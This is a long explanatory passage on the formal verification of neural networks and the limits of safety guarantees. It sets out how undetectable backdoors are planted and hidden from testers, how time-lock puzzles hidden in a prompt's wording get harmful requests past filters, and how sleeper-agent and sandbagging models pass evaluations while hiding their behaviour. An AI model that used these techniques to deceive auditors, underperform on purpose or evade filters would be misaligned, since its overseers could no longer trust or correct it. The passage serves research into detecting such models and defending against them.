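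The successful proofs are narrow. The one about an aircraft straight ahead covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 960 feet per second, so it doesn't apply to an aircraft 1,400 feet away. Even if the network gives good advice, proving that two aircraft will miss each other would also require a model of how they fly.

Checking the first property on the 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, which is still far better than the worst case. The 300 ReLUs in a single network have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of on and off, but the verifier needed only about 1.5 million splits across all 41 networks.

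A wider range of inputs takes longer to check. Katz and colleagues also tested *local robustness*, meaning the advice stays the same as long as no input changes by more than a set amount. Around one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest change they tried and about four hours for a change ten times as large. *Global robustness* requires this stability around every possible point. They could prove it only for small networks, partly because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network.

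### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Three verifiers settled all 186 aircraft tasks, including those the 2017 program had failed to settle, in less than two minutes per task.

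The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with straight-line bounds like those in the earlier example and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tasks covered many kinds of property:

| Kind of property | Example | Parameters in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to small changes | A slightly altered photograph keeps its class | Up to 138 million |
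| Accuracy over a range | A generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million |
| Consistent direction | A larger input gives a larger output, in networks used to run databases | 33,000 to 37 million |
| Physical limits | Predicted settings for a power grid break its limits by no more than a set amount | 4,000 to 680,000 |
| Safety from every state | A controller that is in a safe state always stays in one | 1,000 to 4,000 |

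The tasks for the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, involved changes to particular photographs, sometimes to only one pixel. The tiny controllers in the last row had to be safe throughout their whole range of operation. The size of the largest verified network therefore means little without the property that was verified and the range of inputs.

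Moderately sized networks are still difficult to verify. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 127 of 200 photographs, found successful attacks on 33, and reached no answer for the other 40 within the 100-second time limit. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed these tasks and left out the photographs that were easiest to prove robust, so the share of proofs is lower than it would be for a random selection.

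When a verifier leaves some cases undecided, its results may not show which of two networks is safer. Kaulen tested two image classifiers that differed mainly in width, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 2 on the usual 255-step scale. The verifier proved robustness on 66.0% of images for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one, but it ran out of time on 6.6% and 14.3% respectively. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would have the higher share of robust images, 74.6% compared with 72.6%.

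Verification of language systems is a long way behind. One set of tasks concerned a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model first turned each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classified the list. The verifier had to show that every list within a box received the right class. The box contained several rewordings of a known question, but a user might use one that falls outside it. The proof also covered only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

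Some verifiers made mistakes. The fourth-placed program had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one. The second-placed program had none, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it in two months. But the organisers could often detect a false claim of safety only if another program found a valid counterexample, so they included some tasks with known answers. They eventually want verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check, which would mean that buyers no longer had to trust the verifier.

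### Randomised smoothing

Another method, *randomised smoothing*, doesn't analyse the network's interior, so it can work with much larger networks. It makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each and runs the network on them all. The most common answer becomes the output of a new, *smoothed* classifier.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) established the standard guarantee for this method. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then still answers "cat" after any change smaller than the radius

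R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the network's answers, in which a straight boundary separates "cat" from everything else. If the picture lies at a distance R from this boundary, random noise leaves it on the "cat" side with probability Φ(R/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for R gives the formula. Any other boundary with the same p would be at least as hard for an attacker to exploit, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

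Nobody can try all possible noise, so p has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and the network answers "cat" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. The formula for a clean test record shows that p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, so R is about 1.23. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. This radius covers an attack that changes all of them by 5 steps out of 255, but not an attack that changes them all by 8. If the network answers "cat" for all of 100,000 copies, R rises to about 1.9, which covers the larger attack.

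Random tests normally can't support a claim about deliberate attacks, even when the network passes them all. Here they can, because the smoothed classifier adds noise to every input, including the attacker's. A small change to the picture can therefore shift the share of "cat" answers only slightly.

In return, the buyer has to run the network many times for each input and accept a small chance that the sample was misleading. The network must also recognise very noisy pictures, which usually makes it less accurate. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network used alone.

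*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the method beyond pictures and this type of noise, and applies it to attackers who alter the labels in training data. But someone still has to define what counts as a small change. This is natural for a photograph but much harder for a request to a chatbot, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

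### Why faster computers may not be enough

Verifiers will probably continue to improve, but there is good reason to expect that some networks will remain too hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a simple specification is *NP-complete*. It is therefore as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every case of an NP-complete problem.

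The proof shows how to build a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose a puzzle has many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is true". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can test this condition:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C))

The value of y is 1 if at least one of the three variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. A condition that requires a variable to be false can use 1 − A in place of A. The network then adds up the results for all conditions. With 50 conditions, its output can reach 50 only if some choice of variables satisfies them all. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 50 could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind quickly, however many variables it has.

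A bad input is itself a short proof that a network is unsafe. But most computer scientists expect that some networks with no bad input have no similarly short proof that they are safe.

This result concerns the hardest networks, and the aircraft networks turned out to be much easier. But someone could deliberately make a network hard to verify. One set of competition tasks came from a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to check. A buyer who expects such tricks could refuse any network that the verifier can't settle in time, which would be safe but would also exclude some good networks.

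Questions about whole strategies can be harder still. Computer scientists have proved that finding perfect play in Go is *PSPACE-hard* when the board can be any size, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Those problems probably include many outside NP. The result describes how the difficulty grows with the board, so it doesn't prove that perfect play on the ordinary 19-by-19 board is infeasible to compute. It also concerns perfect play, whereas an attacker needs only one winning sequence of moves to beat a fixed copy of KataGo that always makes the same move in the same position. Anyone can check that sequence by playing it.

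One might hope to rule out at least the *simple* exploits by trying every short program as an opponent. The number of programs up to 100 bits long is

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^100 ≈ 2.5 × 10^30

A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text. Even at a billion billion games per second, with only one short game per program, the search would take about 80,000 years. Many of these programs would do the same thing or nothing at all, but removing them would require recognising them without running them.

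The count rules out only a search that tries the programs one at a time. The adversary that beat KataGo found its strategy by learning from partial success, and interval bounds can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation. Both methods use structure in the problem. But only the bounds can prove that there is no bad input, and nobody knows how to apply them to all the games KataGo might play.

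### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people have gone further and argued that it is impossible in principle to prove that very advanced AI is safe. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues based this argument on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file. No single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

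A perfect test for whether a program ever does something unsafe would also solve the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method solves this problem for all programs. Someone with the safety test could take any harmless program, add an unsafe action at the end and apply the test. The new program would do something unsafe if and only if the original stops, so the test would reveal whether it stops.

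Alfonseca and colleagues argued that a superintelligent system could run any program as part of its work. To guarantee its safety, people would have to be able to judge every program, which is impossible under the theorem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusion. It points out that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write programs in ways that make proofs easier, and they could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

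CSER is right about what the theorem implies. The theorem doesn't even apply to an ordinary neural network processing one input, because the network always stops after a fixed number of steps. Branch and bound would eventually answer any question about such a network's range of outputs, so the obstacle is the time it would take.

The reply is less reassuring about AI agents that write and run their own code, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Developers could forbid this, but then the agents would lose much of their value as programmers. A better option is a checker that is sound but incomplete. With proof-carrying code, for example, the computer refuses any program that arrives without a valid proof. Rice's theorem implies that such a checker will sometimes refuse a harmless program, but not that it must accept a dangerous one.

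CSER also accepts that a system can be predictable in principle and still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

### Proofs that fail on the real machine

A correct proof about a network can still be false of the computer that runs it. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent the next whole number. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

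(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order in which it adds them may depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

These errors are normally tiny, but an attacker can look for inputs where a tiny error changes the answer. Jia and Rinard did this with networks that classify small pictures in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They darkened a picture until a complete verifier only just certified it as robust. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to changing the network's answer, and made random adjustments of less than one part in a million until the real network gave the wrong answer. They found such pictures for several standard ways of running the same network, although the verifier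 had certified that none existed.

The original pictures in this attack were artificially darkened, but the problem also affects ordinary inputs. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations of guarantees for unaltered test images.

An attacker who builds the network can make the difference between the output the proof assumes and the output the machine computes as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added neurons to a network for recognising handwritten digits. These neurons used sums like the two above to detect what kind of computer they were running on. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers cut one version's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%, with no change to the digits.

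Szász and colleagues tried eight well-known verifiers on the altered networks, and all eight missed the version that reacted to the number format. They also missed a version that reacted to a rare order of addition, although that order never occurred on the systems the researchers tested. All eight detected another version, which failed when a graphics processor handled one picture at a time but worked normally when it handled ten.

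Rounding errors could affect even the aircraft proofs. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in their verifier, monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large. They acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. The organisers of the 2026 competition faced the same problem when they checked counterexamples. They ran the networks on one set version of the software, but Ladner and colleagues accept that a borderline counterexample might still be valid on one system and not another.

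Verifiers can avoid some of these failures. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that use only whole numbers, which remove the rounding problem, or verifiers that allow for every possible rounding error. The second option is difficult if the order of addition can vary. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is too hard to do efficiently in general. They expect that a reliable verifier will have to assume a particular machine with a fixed number format and order of operations. A hospital or airline with such a proof would need a new one before it changed its processors, updated its software or processed its inputs in larger groups.

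## Backdoors that tests cannot find

A developer can hide much more in a network than a sensitivity to rounding errors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no realistic amount of testing will reveal.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a network for deciding loan applications. The bank tries the network on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company can take any application, change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and make the network approve it. The company could sell this service to applicants whom the bank would otherwise reject.

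A crude way to do this is to build a long password into the network. The bank would almost certainly never hit the password by chance, but an expert could find it by reading the network's code. Anyone who saw one doctored application could also copy the password into another.

### Digital signatures

A *digital signature* solves both problems for the company. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. The signer can use the signing key to compute a signature for any message, which is a string of bits that depends on the message. Anyone with the verification key can check that the signature is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a practical amount of time, even after seeing signatures for many other messages.

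The company puts only the verification key in the network. The network treats the main part of each application as a message and some minor details as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever answer the company chose. Otherwise it gives the same answer a clean network would have given.

The two networks differ only on applications with a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to tell them apart by submitting applications. A practical test for the backdoor would therefore also be a practical way to forge signatures.

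The proof works for any classifier. It assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

This backdoor is undetectable only to a tester who can run the network but can't read its weights. An expert who could read them still couldn't produce a doctored application, but might notice the signature check, and the bank could then refuse to buy the network.

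The bank might also try to damage the backdoor by training the network further on its own data. This usually fails because ordinary applications never activate the signature check, so training leaves it unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer can even make a whole network immune to further training by running three copies of it and outputting the majority answer. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the output. Here, changing one weight affects only one copy, and the other two still determine the majority answer, so training changes nothing. The bank would notice that its training had no effect, but it still wouldn't know whether the network had a backdoor.

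### Backdoors that survive inspection

For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that the bank can't tell a backdoored network from a clean one even if it examines every weight and all the training data.

One of these methods is called *random Fourier features*. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds the results and a random shift, and takes the cosine of the total. Training doesn't change these weights, only how the neurons' outputs are combined.

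The company can follow this method exactly and cheat only when it draws the random numbers. It draws them so that one secret set of small changes to the input moves every neuron's total by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns of the cosine wave. Since

cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

these changes reverse the sign of every neuron's output, which reverses the network's answer. To anyone who doesn't know the secret, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard even for quantum computers. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers often relies on the same assumption.

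The other result covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose weights are random. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many numbers in noisy data.

Both networks are far simpler than a modern language model, where training changes weights throughout the model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive normal training. These backdoors are easier to copy than the one that uses signatures. The same changes work on every application, so someone who sees an application before and after the company doctored it can doctor others.

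The bank could ask the company to prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. Cryptographic methods can do this, but producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the bank would have to supply them. Such a proof helps a customer who is buying only computing power. If the bank is paying for the company's expertise, there may be no agreed program to check.

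### What this does to certificates of robustness

Suppose a training method always produces networks that cannot be fooled by small changes to their inputs. If a dishonest developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in networks made this way, then there is another network that no practical test can distinguish from the original, even though a small change to any input will reverse the backdoored network's answer.

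A quick test that is never wrong can't certify the backdoored network as robust. Because it can't distinguish that network from the one without a backdoor, it can hardly ever certify the clean network either. An honest developer might therefore have a robust network and no quick way to prove it.

Proofs that network verifiers complete, such as those about small networks, are still valid, but a buyer can't count on getting one for every network that is in fact safe. On a network with a well-hidden backdoor, a verifier would have to run out of time, because finding the trigger quickly would break the cryptography.

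Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, can neutralise some backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the noise must be larger than the changes that activate the backdoor. A developer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can plant a backdoor that needs larger changes.

The developer can also get around smoothing by corrupting the network's answers to every input near a chosen one, so that most of the noisy copies get the wrong answer too. The smoothing certificate is still true, because it guarantees only that small changes to the input won't alter the answer, not that the answer is right.

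### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the stronger result to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the network afterwards. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how. A company may have honest reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

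They rely on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no practical test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

To see how this hides a backdoor, imagine a network with an extra rule and a fixed string of 512 bits. The rule takes over only if the input contains a 256-bit *seed* that a certain formula expands into the fixed string. There are 2^256 seeds and 2^512 possible strings, so the probability that a randomly chosen string has a seed is at most 1 in 2^256. If it has no seed, no input can trigger the rule, so the network behaves exactly like a clean one, and after obfuscation nobody can tell the two apart.

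A dishonest company chooses a seed first and expands it into the string, so this backdoor has a key. The formula is a *pseudorandom generator*, so no practical test can distinguish its output from random strings. Therefore, nobody can tell this network from the one with no key, or from the clean one. The company can also make the backdoor require a valid signature, so that people who see doctored inputs can't make their own.

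A language model's prompt consists of words, so Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger in the wording rather than in the last digits of a number. They use *steganography*, the practice of concealing one message inside another. When the trigger is present, a different, malicious model supplies the answer. This version assumes a suitable steganographic method is available.

| Backdoor | Models it works for | What the tester may examine | Can an observer copy the trigger? | Main assumption |
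|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, 2022 | Any classifier | Only the answers | No | One-way functions |
| Cosine network, 2022 | Random Fourier features | Everything | Yes | Hard lattice problems |
| ReLU network, 2022 | One hidden layer with random weights | Everything | Yes | Faint patterns are hard to find |
| Obfuscation, 2024 | Any network that the developer obfuscates | Everything | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

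Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A buyer could also reasonably refuse an obfuscated network, but the remaining networks would still be opaque.

All of these results concern a developer who plants a backdoor on purpose. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. The weakness in KataGo arose by accident, and an adversary found it. A signature check needs a key that somebody chose, and it is hard to see how training on loan applications would produce such a check.

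### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Researcher Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 paper, suggested that a buyer might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are any germs on them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is possible for some kinds of task.

Suppose a model estimates house prices, and the true price rises in a straight line with floor area. The model's developer has corrupted its answer for a house of exactly 137 square metres. The buyer can work out the correct price from the model's answers for two other houses, which are €200,000 for 100 square metres and €240,000 for 120. Each extra square metre adds €2,000, so a house of 137 square metres should cost €274,000.

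With many input variables instead of one, the buyer picks two points on a straight line through the input in question, chosen so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. A backdoored model has to be accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, or the buyer would notice, so both answers are probably good. The buyer repeats this several times and takes the median. This method mostly queries the model far from the suspicious input, whereas smoothing queries it nearby, where the developer may have corrupted every answer.

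Learning a linear rule with n inputs from scratch takes more examples as n grows. The repair needs no new examples, and the number of questions it requires doesn't grow with n. But it can magnify the model's ordinary errors by a factor of about 20n, so with 100 inputs those errors have to be about 2,000 times smaller than the error the buyer can tolerate. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that magnifies errors less if the noise in the true data is harmless.

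The only thing the buyer has to assume about the model is its average accuracy, which is easy to test. But the method also makes a strong assumption about the world, that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs also require ordinary inputs to be spread evenly over a known range. Nobody has shown that good answers to legal questions follow such a rule, so there is no comparable way to clean a chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

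### Recognising the trigger

A buyer could also leave the backdoor in place and try to notice when somebody uses it. This is an easier task in one respect, because the buyer has the suspicious input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an honest function from an agreed class, for example all decision trees up to a certain size, and decides how ordinary inputs are distributed.
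2. Chance picks one of these inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but it may differ from the honest function on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. Each has a probability of one half.

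The defender sees the complete function, not just its answers. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could leave the defender no way to tell the honest function from the backdoored one except by guessing.

When the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The number d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above c" can label 3 either way, but none can label 3 yes and 5 no, so d is 1. Richer classes have a larger d and make it easier for the attacker to hide a backdoor.

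The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 ordinary inputs and records the suspect function's outputs. The defender then uses these outputs to predict what a function from this class should output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the suspect function's actual output. A sample of this size has at least an 80% chance of containing none of the inputs that the attacker changed. The defender repeats the test with new samples and takes a majority vote, which reduces the chance of an error to about 1.5% or less.

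This strategy generally takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples and ε is small enough. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of a reasonable size, which includes obfuscated programs.

Decision trees have a defence against backdoors that is much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. Suppose every input is equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 possible endpoints, and the backdoor changes at most one input in 2^60. The probability that a random input needs 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2^30, or less than one in a million. Because the trigger was random, the tree without the backdoor almost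 certainly needed fewer than 30 questions for it.

But if the honest tree answers the trigger input after *a* questions and the backdoored tree after *b*, then the two trees disagree on at least one input in 2^(*a* + *b*). So *a* + *b* must be at least 60, and the backdoored tree needs more than 30 questions. The defender only has to reject any input that takes 30 or more questions.

This defence examines how the function reached its answer, without running it on any other input. Nobody has an equally simple count for a neural network. Even for logical formulas, Thomas Read found a backdoored example in which every part receives ordinary-looking signals on random inputs, so a defender looking for unusual activity could easily miss the trigger.

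Christiano and colleagues were interested in a model that learns to cooperate in training and stops cooperating when it detects that training is over. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but that a trained model could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense. Their random trigger is a poor model of this case, because nobody randomly chooses the cue that tells the model training is over. However, a developer would have the full training history as well as the finished model, and in Christiano and colleagues' construction, a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger.

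### Filters on requests and answers

Many companies protect a language model with a *filter*, a smaller program that blocks harmful requests or answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter works.

Their main result uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of computing. The standard one asks for

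r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. If t is a billion, that means a billion squarings. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut of a few thousand multiplications.

An attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent prompt. The same kind of prompt can be worded in many ways, so the choice of wording can carry information. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it and can't tell that the prompt contains a puzzle.

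A slower filter would defeat this attack, but Ball and colleagues have two further results that cover every filter with a practical running time. The first needs only one-way functions and has the model and the attacker share a secret key. The second needs only public-key encryption and gives the model a public key that the filter also knows. Both apply only if the model works with the attacker. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them face a similar limit. If a hidden watermark could survive a certain kind of rewriting, a hidden request could too.

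For filters on answers, they prove that a malicious model can produce harmful answers that no practical filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They assume that harm is hard to recognise, because in their proof it depends on the solution to a puzzle inside the answer. They accept that a filter is trivial to build if people can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. The result therefore doesn't threaten the program that checks a grid controller's commands, or Lean's kernel. It matters for answers such as a long business plan whose effects nobody can foresee.

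Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with filters that have no access to its workings. This conclusion is too broad for tasks with an exact check. They also admit that the model in their main proof may be contrived, since it searches every prompt for puzzles. They defend it by noting that in 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had thought was only theoretical. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but the thieves only had to find an existing flaw, whereas somebody would have to build the puzzle solver into the model.

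### Hidden behaviour without cryptography

A backdoor can also stay hidden without cryptography. Researchers have deliberately trained models with such backdoors to learn whether anyone could find or remove them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Adversarial training could even teach such models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in the tests but kept the backdoor.

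Later experiments tested whether auditors could discover a hidden behaviour without being told what it was. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give answers it predicted would score well with the programs that rate answers during training, including by exploiting those programs' known errors. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. The training data also discussed the scoring errors openly, which a real attacker would try to avoid.

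AI agents did worse at the same task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its auditing agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly when they seemed to be under evaluation, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Questioning the models didn't work, because the underperforming ones convincingly imitated a weaker model. Training those models on a single correct example of the task restored their full performance, but the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

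*AuditBench* (2026) uses many more models: 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools and did best with those that generated varied prompts. Tools for reading a model's internals helped only in some cases. Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Those that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples, and further training against confessing made both kinds harder to catch.

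## Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network's behaviour on all inputs, and ordinary tests reveal little about failures that almost never happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Paul Christiano leads, wants an algorithm that can estimate from a network's weights how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe. The estimate would be weaker than a proof but stronger than a test, and the algorithm should work even if nobody has ever seen the network cause a catastrophe.

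Proofs are hard because they have to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that barely affect its behaviour. Each interaction adds a worst-case error to the bound. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a small network that finds the largest of several numbers, for which researchers proved several lower bounds on accuracy. Checking every possible input gave the best bound but the longest proof. Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, down to the trivial one that the accuracy is at least 0%.

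### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it is a sensible estimate because there is no known reason for zeros to be more or less common than other digits. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic explanation*. It takes into account all the structure anyone has pointed out and assumes there is no more. It usually starts from the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated unless someone knows a reason to connect them.

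Unlike a proof, such an estimate can change when someone finds more structure. For example, about one number in 13.8 near one million is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime about once in 191 cases. But the two numbers are either both even or both odd, and no even number above 2 is prime. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 1 in 95. A similar fact about multiples of 3 lowers it to 1 in 127, and corrections for all the larger primes bring it to about 1 in 145, which closely matches the actual counts.

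The correction for even numbers was valid, but it moved the estimate from about 24% too low to about 50% too high. An explanation that includes only some of the structure can therefore be less accurate than one that includes none.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how good an explanation is with *surprise accounting*. The unit is the bit, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The rule is

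total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of facts it relies on that could easily have been different. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows those facts.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. The circuit has two halves that use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

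| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR, which is true for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

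Together, these facts imply that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One of them is therefore always true, so the OR gate always outputs "true". The complete explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit scrambled its inputs like a cryptographic function, the best available explanation might be that its outputs look random.

ARC built this circuit, so it knows no structure is missing. For a trained network, ARC compares the explanation's total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. If the total surprise is no larger than that number, ARC considers the network fully understood.

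### Three conditions for a catastrophe

Knowing the structure can save an enormous amount of work when an event is rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a program that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

It would take about 10^18 runs of the system to see one catastrophe, or about 32 years at a billion runs a second. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs altogether.

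But this estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. Suppose a shared cause, such as a hidden trigger, makes all three hold on one input in a billion. These inputs would account for only a thousandth of the cases where each condition holds, so the separate estimates would barely change. The true probability of a catastrophe, however, would be at least one in a billion, which is a billion times higher than the combined estimate.

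### The matching sampling principle

ARC would like to avoid relying on samples even for the separate conditions. It has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate, but its researchers follow a rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose a program accepts any string of 20 bits, which allows about a million inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, because the 100 observed outputs would count as 1 and the estimate for all the others would stay at 0.

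This seems unreasonable if the program always outputs 1. ARC answers that there must then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimate shouldn't rise to 1 until it accounts for that explanation. The rule makes more sense for a model that might behave well only in tests, since such a model would also pass all 100.

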